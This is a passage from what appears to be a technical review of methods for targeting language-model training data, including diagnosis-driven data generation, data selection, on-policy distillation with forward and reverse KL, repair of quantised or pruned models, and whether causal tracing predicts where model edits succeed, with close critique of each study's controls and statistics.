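TableDreamer trains models to answer questions about tables, such as working out a growth rate from a company's accounts. It selects training data by finding individual questions the model fails, without using a list of weak abilities. A language model first invents tables of varying size, layout and subject, and writes questions about them. It then creates variations by adding reasoning steps, inventing new kinds of task or rearranging the table. The model under diagnosis answers every question, and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a stronger model's answer. Questions whose answers score below 3 go into the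 training set and become the starting points for the next round of variations.

Zheng and colleagues ran two rounds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives its average accuracy, in per cent, over ten table benchmarks.

| Training data | Written by | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.07 |
| Questions picked at random | Llama-3.1-70B | 27,000 | 52.73 |
| Questions the model failed | Llama-3.1-70B | 27,000 | 56.02 |
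| More questions the model failed | Llama-3.1-70B | 52,000 | 56.80 |
| All generated questions | GPT-4o | 34,000 | 56.28 |
| Questions the model failed | GPT-4o | 27,000 | 60.69 |

The second and third rows are the closest to a matched control. Random picks added 3.66 points and failed questions added another 3.29, so the diagnosis accounts for nearly half of the total gain. At this scale, nearly doubling the number of failed questions added less than one point, far less than choosing failed questions over random ones did.

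The choice of teacher model, which writes the questions and answers, had an even larger effect. With the same method and number of examples, GPT-4o's data gave a score 4.67 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B's. A developer with a weak teacher may gain more by replacing it than by improving the diagnosis.

Selecting questions that a model fails also selects hard questions, which might be better training material for any model. Zheng and colleagues tested this indirectly by training three other models on the data chosen from Llama's failures. The selected data raised their average scores by 0.78, 1.31 and 2.57 points over training on all 34,000 questions, compared with 4.41 points for Llama. The benefit therefore seems to be partly general and partly specific to the diagnosed model. However, these figures have no error bars, and the four models differ in many other ways.

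On one of the ten benchmarks, which tests unusual tasks such as finding the only empty cell in a table, two of the three other models did better with the unselected data, one of them by five points. Concentrating on Llama's failures may have removed variety that those models needed.

### CRAFT: diagnosing the parts of an answer

EvalTree finds the topics a model gets wrong, but not what its answers lack. CRAFT tries to identify what is missing by using rubrics, which list the requirements an answer must meet. For a question about a company's finances, one requirement might be to identify the right cash-flow figure and another to calculate a ratio from it. A model that meets the second requirement but not the first needs training on reading accounts rather than on calculating ratios.

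Gupta and colleagues took their rubrics from PRBench, a collection of professional questions that call for long written answers. Its finance section has 629 questions and 10,806 requirements, and its legal section has 532 questions and 9,637 requirements. The method has five stages:

1. Describe: a language model reads each requirement with its question and writes a short description of the ability needed to meet it.
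2. Group: K-means collects similar descriptions into small groups, and a language model merges these into broader ones, level by level. PRBench's own categories form the top two levels of the tree, which has six in all.
3. Score: the model under diagnosis answers every question, and a judge decides whether each answer meets each requirement. Every group gets a pass rate.
4. Select: a search from the top of the tree picks groups whose pass rate is below a strict limit, then relaxes the limit until it has enough. Each group must have more than 30 requirements. Once the search picks a group, it skips all the groups above and below it.
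5. Generate: a language model writes 40 prompts for each weak group, and a teacher answers them.

The training budget was about 1,000 examples, which is enough for 25 groups.

The fourth stage picks the lowest-scoring groups without a significance test, so some of them will have scored low by chance. The limit of 30 requirements protects against this less than it appears to, because each question has about 17 requirements and 31 could come from only a few answers. One badly misread question could then make a whole ability look weak.

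### Results on 13 other benchmarks

Gupta and colleagues compared CRAFT with two alternatives. One uses EvalTree to group whole questions and targets the weak groups. The other bases new prompts on randomly chosen PRBench questions. All three used the same teacher, number of examples and training settings.

CRAFT tested the trained models on seven legal and six finance benchmarks, none of which requires long written answers. The tasks include answering multiple-choice bar exam questions, judging whether a contract supports a statement, doing calculations from company reports, and classifying financial news as positive or negative. This makes CRAFT a much harder test of transfer than EvalTree's own experiment. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

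| Model | Domain | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Legal | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Legal | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Legal | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

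CRAFT has the highest average in seven of the eight rows and beats random selection by a mean of 3.1 points. EvalTree beats random selection by a mean of only 0.7 points and trails it in three rows. So grouping by question, which helped within MATH, did little for tests in other formats.

CRAFT's results are more convincing in finance than in law. Across four models and six finance tests, it came first in 19 of 24 comparisons. In law, it came first in 11 of 28, where three equally good methods would each win about nine. Five of those 11 wins were on Llama. For Qwen3-4B, most of CRAFT's legal lead over random selection comes from one benchmark, LegalBench, where it scored 66.1% against 52.5%.

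For Gemma, CRAFT beats EvalTree on the legal benchmarks only because of the bar exam questions. Without them, EvalTree would be slightly ahead. CRAFT scored 24.2% on these questions and EvalTree 15.8%, but each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. A score well below that usually means that the model's answers aren't in the expected form.

Qwen3-8B's results also include a large trade-off that its average doesn't show. Its finance average was one point higher with CRAFT than with random selection because it scored six to ten points higher on each of the three classification tests. But on FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings, it scored 12.7% with CRAFT and 21.8% with random selection. On TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, it scored 36.5 with CRAFT and 48.8 with random selection.

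### How much the diagnosis explains

Gupta and colleagues calculated CRAFT's error bars by repeatedly sampling answers from one trained model. The error bars therefore leave out the variation from generating the data and training again, which a developer using the method would do. Zeng and colleagues repeated their training, and their results imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 1.5 points between runs. If CRAFT's runs vary about as much, its finance leads for Qwen3-4B and Llama are probably real, but the leads of around one point for the other two models could be chance.

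Gupta and colleagues also tested versions of CRAFT that choose all the weak groups from a single level of the tree. With Llama, these gave legal averages of 43.6% and 40.1%, depending on the level, compared with 50.3% for the usual search across levels. They take this as evidence that the usual search works. But random selection had given 46.9%, so both single-level versions did worse than random selection despite targeting measured weaknesses. Either the choice of level is extremely important, or scores change a lot from one set of 1,000 examples to another.

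The published results allow one direct check on this, because the usual version of CRAFT appears in both experiments. Qwen3-4B's legal average is 53.0% in the first and 50.4% in the second. The lower figure would put CRAFT behind EvalTree's 51.7%.

The comparison with random selection has another problem that repeated training wouldn't solve. CRAFT's prompt writer gets a precise description of an ability and of the abilities around it, while the random method supplies only sample questions. Those descriptions might produce clearer and more varied prompts even if the abilities were not weak. Gupta and colleagues could isolate the effect of the diagnosis by generating data in the same way for groups chosen at random from the tree, or for the groups with the highest pass rates. If the results were just as good, the benefit would come from how the tree organises the subject rather than from the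 pass rates.

The CRAFT paper reports no scores for the models before training, so CRAFT's examples may have improved the models or only harmed them less than the other examples did. Harm is plausible because training on long written answers can make a model worse at tests that expect a letter or a number. The paper also doesn't report whether the trained models met more of the requirements they had failed.

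All six authors work at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers should use evaluations to decide what data to collect. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes an independent replication with untrained models and several training runs more valuable.

### Selecting from data that already exists

A developer with a large pool of training examples may prefer to select from it than to write new ones. One way to do this is to look for examples whose gradients resemble those of the questions the model should learn to answer. If training takes one small step of size η on an example, the loss on a target question changes by about

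−η × (gradient on the example · gradient on the target question)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the gradient on the target question is (2, 1). An example with gradient (1, 2) gives a product of 4, so training on it should reduce the loss on the target. An example with gradient (1, −3) gives −1, so training on it should do slight harm.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues made this practical for language models in *LESS* (2024). A full gradient has one entry for every weight, far too many to store for each example, so they computed gradients for a small adapter and compressed them. They compared only the gradients' directions, because short examples tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection. Training on the best-matching 5% of a pool often gave better results than training on all of it.

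Results at larger scale have been less encouraging. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), Ivison, Zhang and colleagues selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. Many selection methods did worse than random choice, even though they used more compute. The best results came from a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of the examples and the target questions.

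Part of the reason may be that a large random sample already covers most weaknesses. Suppose 1% of the examples in a pool exercise some weak ability. A random sample of 1,000 then contains about ten of them, compared with the 40 that CRAFT would generate. A random sample of a million contains about 10,000, and the model may learn little from additional ones.

### A commercial test

Alibaba's team used diagnosis to guide changes to much more text. They found that their base model did poorly when buyers' wording differed from formal engineering standards, for example when a buyer misspelled the name of a steel. They rewrote standards and manuals in ten genres and eight styles, including buyer–seller conversations. They also corrected suspect figures and outdated references, and generated extra questions in areas where the model often failed. The rewritten material went into a training collection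 of about 100 billion tokens.

The team then fine-tuned two models on the same examples, one with this extra stage of training and one without. The model with the extra stage scored 2.97 points higher at turning buyers' requests into structured specifications (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 3.86). This is good evidence that the stage as a whole helped, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis did, because the other model was not trained on any of the additional industrial text. A matched control would be trained on the same amount of industrial text, without the rewriting and targeted questions.

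A trial of the new system, with about 100,000 users a day in each group, found a 4.25% increase in the value of goods sold. Few studies measure an outcome so close to what the developer wants. But the new system also answered in 1.5 seconds instead of six or seven, so customers may have bought more because they waited less.

### Losses in other abilities

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples risks catastrophic forgetting. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report tests outside the subjects they trained on, so their models may have become worse at other subjects.

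Zheng and colleagues checked whether training on TableDreamer's data weakened Llama's general abilities. Its MMLU score rose from 69.41% to 69.73%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing at least 25 sentences, fell only from 74.83% to 74.11%. Another model built from Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers had trained on 20,000 manually collected table examples, scored 15.55% on MMLU and 28.53% on IFEval. That comparison exaggerates the damage, since this model started from a version of Llama without instruction training. Its MMLU score is also below the 25% expected from guessing, which again suggests answers in the wrong form more than lost knowledge.

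A better-controlled experiment suggests that the form of the training answers can determine how well a gain carries over to other data. Zheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 120,000 human-labelled examples from seven of their table benchmarks. It averaged 65.27% on those seven, compared with 60.46% when trained on TableDreamer's 27,000 synthetic examples. But on questions about airline companies' tables, which were in neither training set, the human-labelled data lowered its score from 43.63% to 27.20%, while TableDreamer's data raised it to 53.22%. The researchers attribute the difference to the human-written answers, which average fewer than two words in four of the seven benchmarks, while the synthetic answers include the reasoning. The synthetic tables and tasks were also more varied, which may explain part of the difference.

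Developers can reduce such losses by mixing general text into the training data, but training on that text takes compute. Alibaba's team used general text for about 60 billion of its 100 billion tokens.

### When targeting beats more data

Targeting helps most when the developer can use only a few examples and the model's weaknesses are rare in ordinary data. It added about two points on MATH with 128 examples and three on table questions with 27,000, both on tests similar to the diagnostic questions. It is also worth trying when more data of the same kind has stopped helping. TableDreamer had nearly reached that point, and adding another 25,000 examples raised its scores less than targeting the first 27,000 did.

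The case for targeted data is weaker when the developer already has a large and varied pool, or when the teacher shares the student's weakness. It is weaker still when the model will face tasks in a different form from the diagnostic questions. CRAFT's finance results suggest that gains can carry over to tasks in a different form, but its legal results are close to chance. KITE's small lead over human-written data suggests that a developer who already has good human data may gain very little.

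A small trial can show whether targeted data helps a particular model more than untargeted data. The developer can generate 500 examples of each kind with the same teacher, train three copies of the model on each set, and compare all six with the original. The tests should include the weak ability, new tasks in other formats, and a few abilities that the model must not lose. If the two sets give similar results, the developer can skip the diagnosis and spend the money on a better teacher.

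## Teaching a smaller model from its own errors

Even a strong teacher's answers may be of little use if they are too unlike what the student would write. The student learns to reproduce these answers, but then makes mistakes that never appear in them. A developer can avoid this by finding where the student's own attempts go wrong and getting the teacher's guidance at those points. How much the student learns depends partly on how the developer measures the disagreement between the two models.

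### Forward and reverse KL divergence

At each position in a text, the teacher and the student both give a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's,

forward KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

reverse KL = sum over tokens of q × ln(q / p)

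Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher and student give every token the same probability. Forward KL is large when the student gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, and reverse KL is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the student is too small to match them exactly. The table compares two imperfect students.

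| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Training with forward KL favours the student that covers both good tokens, even though it picks the bad one a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the student that almost always picks a good token, even though it rarely picks the other good one. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often choose reverse KL for small students for this reason. However, the resulting student is overconfident, because it gives 98% probability to one token when the teacher was evenly split between two.

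### On-policy distillation

A student trained only on its teacher's text learns to continue good text. Once it makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike its training examples, and more mistakes tend to follow. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates its next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions, and then the student writes new answers. The standard loss is the reverse KL, averaged over the tokens the student wrote.

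The developer therefore chooses the source of the text and the direction of KL separately. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested both choices with an artificial task that separates facts from skills. The facts were tables that map each pair of digits to a random digit, so a model can only memorise them. The skill was combining several table lookups in the right order.

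Four models were trained on 20 tables and on chains of lookups, in which each step uses the result of the one before. Copies of each model then became specialised teachers. One learned five more tables, and another learned to solve branching problems, in which the model must keep one result while working out another, then combine the two. Each teacher taught a copy of the original model by on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

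The branching teacher passed its skill on well. Its students solved an average of 79.1% of branching problems with structures they had not seen, compared with 0.7% for a control taught by an unchanged copy of itself. Students of the other teacher answered only 13.1% of questions about the new tables, compared with 0.03% for their control.

But the paper's title is overstated, because the failure came from reverse KL and not from using the student's text. When Tang and Yang kept the student's text and switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Qwen's accuracy on new branching structures hardly changed (76.8% with reverse KL, 76.4% with forward KL).

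The mathematics of training shows why. A model calculates its probabilities from a score for each token, and a small training step raises a token's score in proportion to

forward KL: p − q

reverse KL: q × (total reverse KL + ln(p / q))

Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 and two wrong answers 0.01 each, while the student gives the right answer 0.001, the first wrong answer 0.989 and the second 0.010. Training on forward KL pushes up the right answer's logit with a strength of 0.98. Reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of 0.011, less than the 0.045 it applies to the second wrong answer. Reverse KL is large here because the student is confidently wrong, but its push on each answer is multiplied by the student's probability for that answer, so an answer the student almost never gives barely moves.

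The table results may understate how much the students learned. Each question needs four lookups, and Tang and Yang count an answer as right only if all four digits are correct. Qwen answered about 11% of questions correctly with reverse KL, which is what a student would score if it got each digit right 57.5% of the time. Guessing would get 10% of digits right. In one published mistake, the student got three of the four digits right, writing 0135 instead of 8135.

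A test with real facts is less ambiguous. The researchers trained a teacher on 809 questions about recent events until it answered 84.55% of them correctly. They then distilled it into a student using reverse KL on the same questions, but the student's accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. The matching test for skills is weaker evidence. A student distilled from a maths teacher improved from 17.4% to 23.9% on competition problems, but that is only 13 more problems out of 201, and the facts teacher's student also solved four more than before.

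### Sorting a student's mistakes

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, let the pattern of a student's mistakes decide what kind of correction the teacher writes. The student answers each maths problem five times. Problems with at least one wrong answer go into three groups:

- stubborn: at least three answers are wrong, and at least 80% of the wrong ones are the same
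- inconsistent: at least three answers are wrong, but they agree less
- sporadic: one or two answers are wrong.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, is given one wrong attempt and writes five corrections, with instructions that depend on the type of failure. A stubborn failure suggests a fixed misconception, so the teacher is told to address it from several angles. An inconsistent failure suggests that the student has no reliable method, so the teacher is told to supply a complete one. A sporadic failure is probably a slip, so the teacher is told to change only the faulty step. Each correction keeps the student's correct opening steps word for word, so the new reasoning starts from a point the student reaches by itself.

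The method discards corrections with a wrong final answer. From the rest, it picks the one that the student would be most likely to write, using

score = average of ln(student's probability) over the tokens in the first eight sentences after the kept opening.

Scoring only these sentences matters because the hard part of the correction is short, and an average over the whole correction would mostly measure the easy part. In 200 examples, the average log-probability fell from about −0.85 to −3.5 where the correction diverged from the student's output, which means a typical token's probability fell from 43% to 3%. The average recovered within about 25 tokens.

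Finally, the student trains on the chosen corrections. In 90% of the examples, the prompt includes the wrong attempt, and the student learns to write a short note on the error followed by the corrected solution. The rest contain only the problem and the solution.

Zhu and colleagues ran two controls that used the same problems, teacher and number of examples. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five maths benchmarks.

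| What the student learned from | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's ordinary solutions | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| A correct correction picked at random | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| The correction the student was most likely to write | 79.0 | 80.0 |

The full method scores 3.1 and 1.9 points higher than ordinary distillation. Corrections based on the student's errors account for only 0.7 and 0.9 points of these gains, and choosing the easiest correction accounts for the rest. Repeated training runs of the full method varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the benefit of the corrections alone is small enough to be uncertain.

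Zhu and colleagues conclude instead that sorting the failures provides most of the gain. When they used one correction prompt for every failure, Llama's average fell from 79.0% to 72.9%. But that is three points below the score from training on the teacher's ordinary solutions, so the single prompt must have been harmful. It called for minimal changes even when the student had no workable method to repair. Assigning the three prompts to problems at random would be a fairer test of the sorting.

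The gains extended to problems from other sources. On three collections of word problems not used in training, Llama's lead over ordinary distillation averaged 4.2 points, compared with 1.6 on the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems. For DeepSeek-Math, the leads were 2.6 and 0.8 points. All of these are maths tests, so they don't measure whether the gains extend to other subjects. The comparisons also omit the students' scores before training.

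The teacher's diagnosis was sometimes wrong too. Zhu and colleagues checked 50 attempts by hand and found that the teacher had located the first error correctly in 44. Such mistakes may not matter much. Moving the end of the kept opening by one step in 12% of the cases that had one, then choosing corrections again, lowered DeepSeek-Math's average only from 80.0% to 79.7%.

### Correcting an agent at the turn where it went wrong

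*SteerDistill* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) repairs models damaged by quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. The teacher is the original 16-bit model, and the student is the same model with most weights stored in four or two bits. Both models work as agents, carrying out tasks over many turns. In one task, the student tries to read a file without first entering the folder that contains it.

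For each task the student fails, the method works through these steps:

1. Find a run in which the teacher succeeded at the same task.
2. Compare what happened to the environment in the two runs, such as changes to files or a database, and find the first turn where they differ.
3. Restore the environment to its state before that turn.
4. Have the teacher write a hint that describes what the student overlooked and gives a rule for what to do.
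5. Let the student try again with the hint. If the result doesn't match the teacher's run, the teacher revises the hint, for up to four attempts.
6. Once an attempt matches, let the student continue without the hint. If the task still fails, look for the next difference.

Because the student must eventually act correctly without hints, training at corrected turns uses forward KL to move the student's unhinted probabilities towards those it had with the hint. At all other turns, training uses reverse KL to move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

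The choice of forward KL fits the arithmetic above, because the student rarely took the correct action and reverse KL gives the weakest push toward rare actions. In a test on turns where the student had gone wrong, four attempts without a hint produced a correct action 9.6% of the time, compared with 82.3% with hints.

On five agent benchmarks, the original Qwen3-8B averaged 53.54. With weights stored in four bits and no retraining, it averaged 46.36. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised this to 50.38 and SteerDistill to 53.18. With two-bit weights, the corresponding scores were 18.86, 39.58 and 42.97.

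Cui and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the four-bit model's scores on BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call software tools.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original 16-bit model | 46.89 |
| Full SteerDistill | 46.84 |
| Reverse KL at every turn | 45.29 |
| Teacher writes the corrected turn itself | 45.06 |
| Forward KL at every turn | 44.58 |
| Student retries without a hint | 44.46 |
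| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 44.43 |
| Correction at a random turn | 43.52 |
| No check that the correction worked | 42.18 |

The random-turn version is a good control for the diagnosis because it uses the same kind of hints, placed without regard to where the run went wrong. It scores 3.32 points lower than the full method. Both this version and the one that accepts corrections without checking them do slightly worse than ordinary on-policy distillation. Hints seem to help only when they address a real error and the result has been verified.

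Hints from a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also led to a lower score (45.27) than hints from the student's own 16-bit version. Cui and colleagues do not explain why. These differences appear to come from single training runs, so the smaller ones could be due to chance.

The tool-use gains extend beyond the training tasks. The student trained on a separate set of tool-use tasks before being tested on BFCL and τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. It scored 2.4 points higher on BFCL and 3.0 points higher on τ²-Bench than a student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation. For the shopping and household benchmarks, however, the student trained in the same kind of environment it was tested in.

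SteerDistill needs a successful teacher run, an environment the developer can rewind, and a reliable way to compare results. File systems and simulated shops offer these, but a conversation with a real customer doesn't.

### Matching the remedy to the error

When a model writes database queries, it is easy to see which mistakes each kind of training removes. In *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL*, Thaker and Bresler (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to turn questions into SQL, the standard query language. A query with a syntactic error won't run, usually because it names a column that doesn't exist, while a query with a semantic error runs but returns the wrong result.

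The experiment compared three kinds of training. One used correct queries without reasoning. In the other two, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before each query, either freely or as a structured plan listing the steps a database would take. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers in each category. The remaining answers contained no query.

| Training | Correct | Syntactic errors | Semantic errors |
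|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 24.6 | 53.8 |
| Correct queries only | 34.3 | 23.6 | 33.0 |
| Free reasoning | 36.9 | 21.2 | 39.8 |
| Structured plan | 45.0 | 16.8 | 37.8 |

Training on correct queries cut semantic errors by 20.8 points but left syntactic errors almost unchanged, so it would have done little for a developer whose main problem was invented column names. Structured plans removed the most syntactic errors, and that reduction accounts for 4.4 points of their 8.1-point lead over free reasoning.

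The comparison between free and structured reasoning is fair, because both models were trained on 1,000 examples from the same teacher and each was tested with the kind of prompt it had been trained on. The model trained on correct queries had more than 9,000 examples but was at a disadvantage, because its test prompt asked for a plan it had never learned to write. When Thaker and Bresler gave the free-reasoning model that prompt, its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 29.2%. Training on correct queries may therefore work better than the table suggests.

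The error counts can also mislead, because each answer gets only one label. Of the untrained model's syntactic failures, structured plans turned 29% into correct answers and 41% into semantic errors. The queries in the second group now run, which is an improvement, but they give the wrong result and so add to the semantic count.

Free reasoning still did better than structured plans on queries that join several tables, and its answers used about a quarter as many tokens. A developer choosing between them would need to know which kinds of query matter.

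In that study the error analysis came after the training, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, diagnosed the student first and used the diagnosis to design its training. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B, used a search tool to answer questions that require several facts. It stored fewer facts than its 32-billion-parameter teacher but searched less often, and many of its wrong answers were guesses.

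Ordinary distillation barely changed how often the student searched. It searched 1.72 times per question before training and 1.89 times afterwards, compared with 3.02 for the teacher. The teacher sometimes answered from memory, and the student learned to do the same without having the knowledge. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only the runs in which the teacher looked up every fact. Trained on these, the student searched 2.47 times per question and scored 57.6 on HotpotQA, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, against 47.9 with ordinary distillation and 60.3 for the teacher. The gain over ordinary distillation is 9.7 points. The abstract mistakenly gives it as 15.3, which is the gain over the untrained student.

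The benefit carried over to some other benchmarks but not all. The student scored 70.6 on Bamboogle, compared with 53.2 with ordinary distillation. On BrowseComp-Plus, which has much harder research questions, it scored 10.0, compared with 10.1 with ordinary distillation, so its failures there probably have a different cause.

The student performed worse when it could decide when to search. When it answered from memory just the 5% of queries it was most confident about, its HotpotQA score fell by 4.8 points, while the teacher's fell by 0.3 with the same change. If a student lacks facts, as Tang and Yang's results suggest it often will after distillation, teaching it to look them up may be more practical than transferring them.

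### Faults in the teacher's signal

One reason distillation sometimes makes a student worse, according to Zhan and colleagues, is that teachers can favour wrong answers. They sampled 16 answers per question from small Gemma and Qwen models and compared right and wrong answers to the same question. With Gemma teachers, the wrong answer had the lower distillation loss for 22–27% of maths questions. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the figure was 65.6%, higher than the 59.7% with the 8-billion-weight teacher.

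These percentages may partly reflect answer length. The loss is a sum over tokens, so a short wrong answer can have a lower loss than a long right one even if the teacher doesn't prefer the wrong answer. Still, the result is a reason to check final answers wherever possible, as Zhu, Wang and Shen do. On-policy distillation doesn't do this by default.

The loss can also be numerically unstable. Reverse KL is an average over text that the student would write. To estimate it from whole texts written by the teacher, the developer has to weight each text by

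student's probability for the whole text / teacher's probability for the whole text.

If the student's probability is 10% lower than the teacher's at each of 500 tokens, the text's weight is about 10⁻²³. If it is 10% higher, the weight is about 5 × 10²⁰. A few texts can therefore dominate the estimate. For one pair of Gemma models on open-ended questions, Zhan and colleagues estimated the KL divergence at almost 100 billion from the teacher's text and 295 from the student's own. Some of their estimates were negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence. These weights are unnecessary when the student writes the text.

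Much of the signal can still be noise, because the KL sum covers the model's whole vocabulary, including common words such as "the" in places where they make no sense. The teacher and student give these words slightly different tiny probabilities, and the differences add up. Much of the training can then go toward reducing differences that don't affect the answer. One remedy is to compare the models only on the teacher's most likely tokens. Cui, Li and colleagues kept the top 64 in the ordinary on-policy distillation they used for comparison.

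Zhan and colleagues link these faults to students that are confidently wrong, fail to correct themselves, or produce broken stretches of text. They also tried to control them by training the teacher before distillation, with the objective

task reward − β × KL(new teacher, original teacher) + η × KL(new teacher, small model).

A positive β keeps the new teacher close to the original. If η is negative, training also moves the teacher towards the small model, which should make the teacher easier to learn from. If η is positive, training moves the teacher away from the small model. In the reported experiments, teachers trained with a positive η kept their own performance, but the performance of students distilled from them collapsed. A company could use a positive η to stop competitors from copying its model through its outputs.

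### Restoring a pruned model

Distillation can also recover performance lost to pruning, with the unpruned model as the teacher. NVIDIA's Minitron models (2024) are an early large-scale example. NVIDIA started with a model of 15 billion weights, used importance scores from a small calibration set to decide what to remove, and trained the remaining weights to match the original's output probabilities. This produced models with eight and four billion weights, each using up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch. Training the whole family took only 1.8 times less compute, because NVIDIA still had to train the largest model from scratch.

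The distillation loss and text probably affect which abilities a pruned model recovers as much as the pruning does. In the UniComp comparison, pruning with Wanda reduced LLaMA-3.1-8B's reasoning much more than its knowledge. If that drop in reasoning is mainly a loss of skill, on-policy distillation should suit it well. Facts that pruning has erased are harder to recover, and Tang and Yang's experiments suggest using forward KL for them. However, those experiments used facts the student had never learned. A pruned model may still retain traces of the facts it lost, which could make them easier to relearn.

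Quantising Qwen3-8B's weights to two bits, a severe compression, lowered its scores on the five agent benchmarks by 35 points on average. Distillation with SteerDistill recovered about 70% of that loss, and the share was similar across benchmarks, from 65% on τ²-Bench to 74% on BFCL. But each student was trained for the kind of task it was tested on, so these results don't measure the effect on its other abilities.

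Distillation could easily restore some of a pruned model's abilities more than others. After Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B using web text, it could hardly program, and distilling it on more web text would give it few chances to relearn. The distillation data should therefore include text that exercises the abilities with the lowest retention scores, and enough other text to protect the rest.

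## Choosing layers and training examples by looking inside the model

A developer who fine-tunes or distils a model can train all of its weights or only some of them. An obvious plan is to find the layers or heads that carry a behaviour and train only those. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around this plan, which they call "Locate, Steer, and Improve". It assumes that the place where a behaviour is found is the best place to change it. Researchers often run that assumption together with two weaker claims about a part of a model:

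- involvement: disturbing the part changes the behaviour
- sufficiency: changing only that part can produce the behaviour the developer wants
- superiority: changing that part works better than changing an equal amount of the model elsewhere.

Localisation experiments usually test whether a part of the model is involved in a behaviour, and a successful edit shows that changing that part is enough to change the behaviour. A developer deciding what to train relies on that part being a better choice than others, which only a comparison with other parts can show.

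### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is a well-known way to locate facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three runs of the model:

1. Clean run: the model processes the prompt, and the researcher saves its activations at every token and layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
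2. Corrupted run: the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Restored run: the researcher repeats the corrupted run, but at one token and layer puts back the activation saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The result is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

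If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where the model carries information about the answer. Restoring a single layer usually has little effect, so researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once.

On average, the feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers have large effects at the last token of the subject. ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward weight matrix, edits a layer chosen on that basis.

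### Whether tracing predicts successful edits

Hase and colleagues tested this choice on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

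The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If the best place to edit a fact were the layer where its tracing effect is largest, we would expect a positive correlation.

Hase and colleagues then compared two regressions that predict each edit's score. The first uses only the layer edited, so it predicts the average score at that layer. The second also uses the fact's tracing effect at that layer. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

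ROME leaves little for tracing to predict, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the study also covered three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was therefore still unexplained, yet tracing never added more than 3.2%. It added the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that copies the set-up of causal tracing but has little practical use.

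Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Tracing can therefore correctly locate the information and still be a poor guide to where to intervene. They tested only short factual prompts in English, on models no larger than GPT-J.

### Edits at random heads

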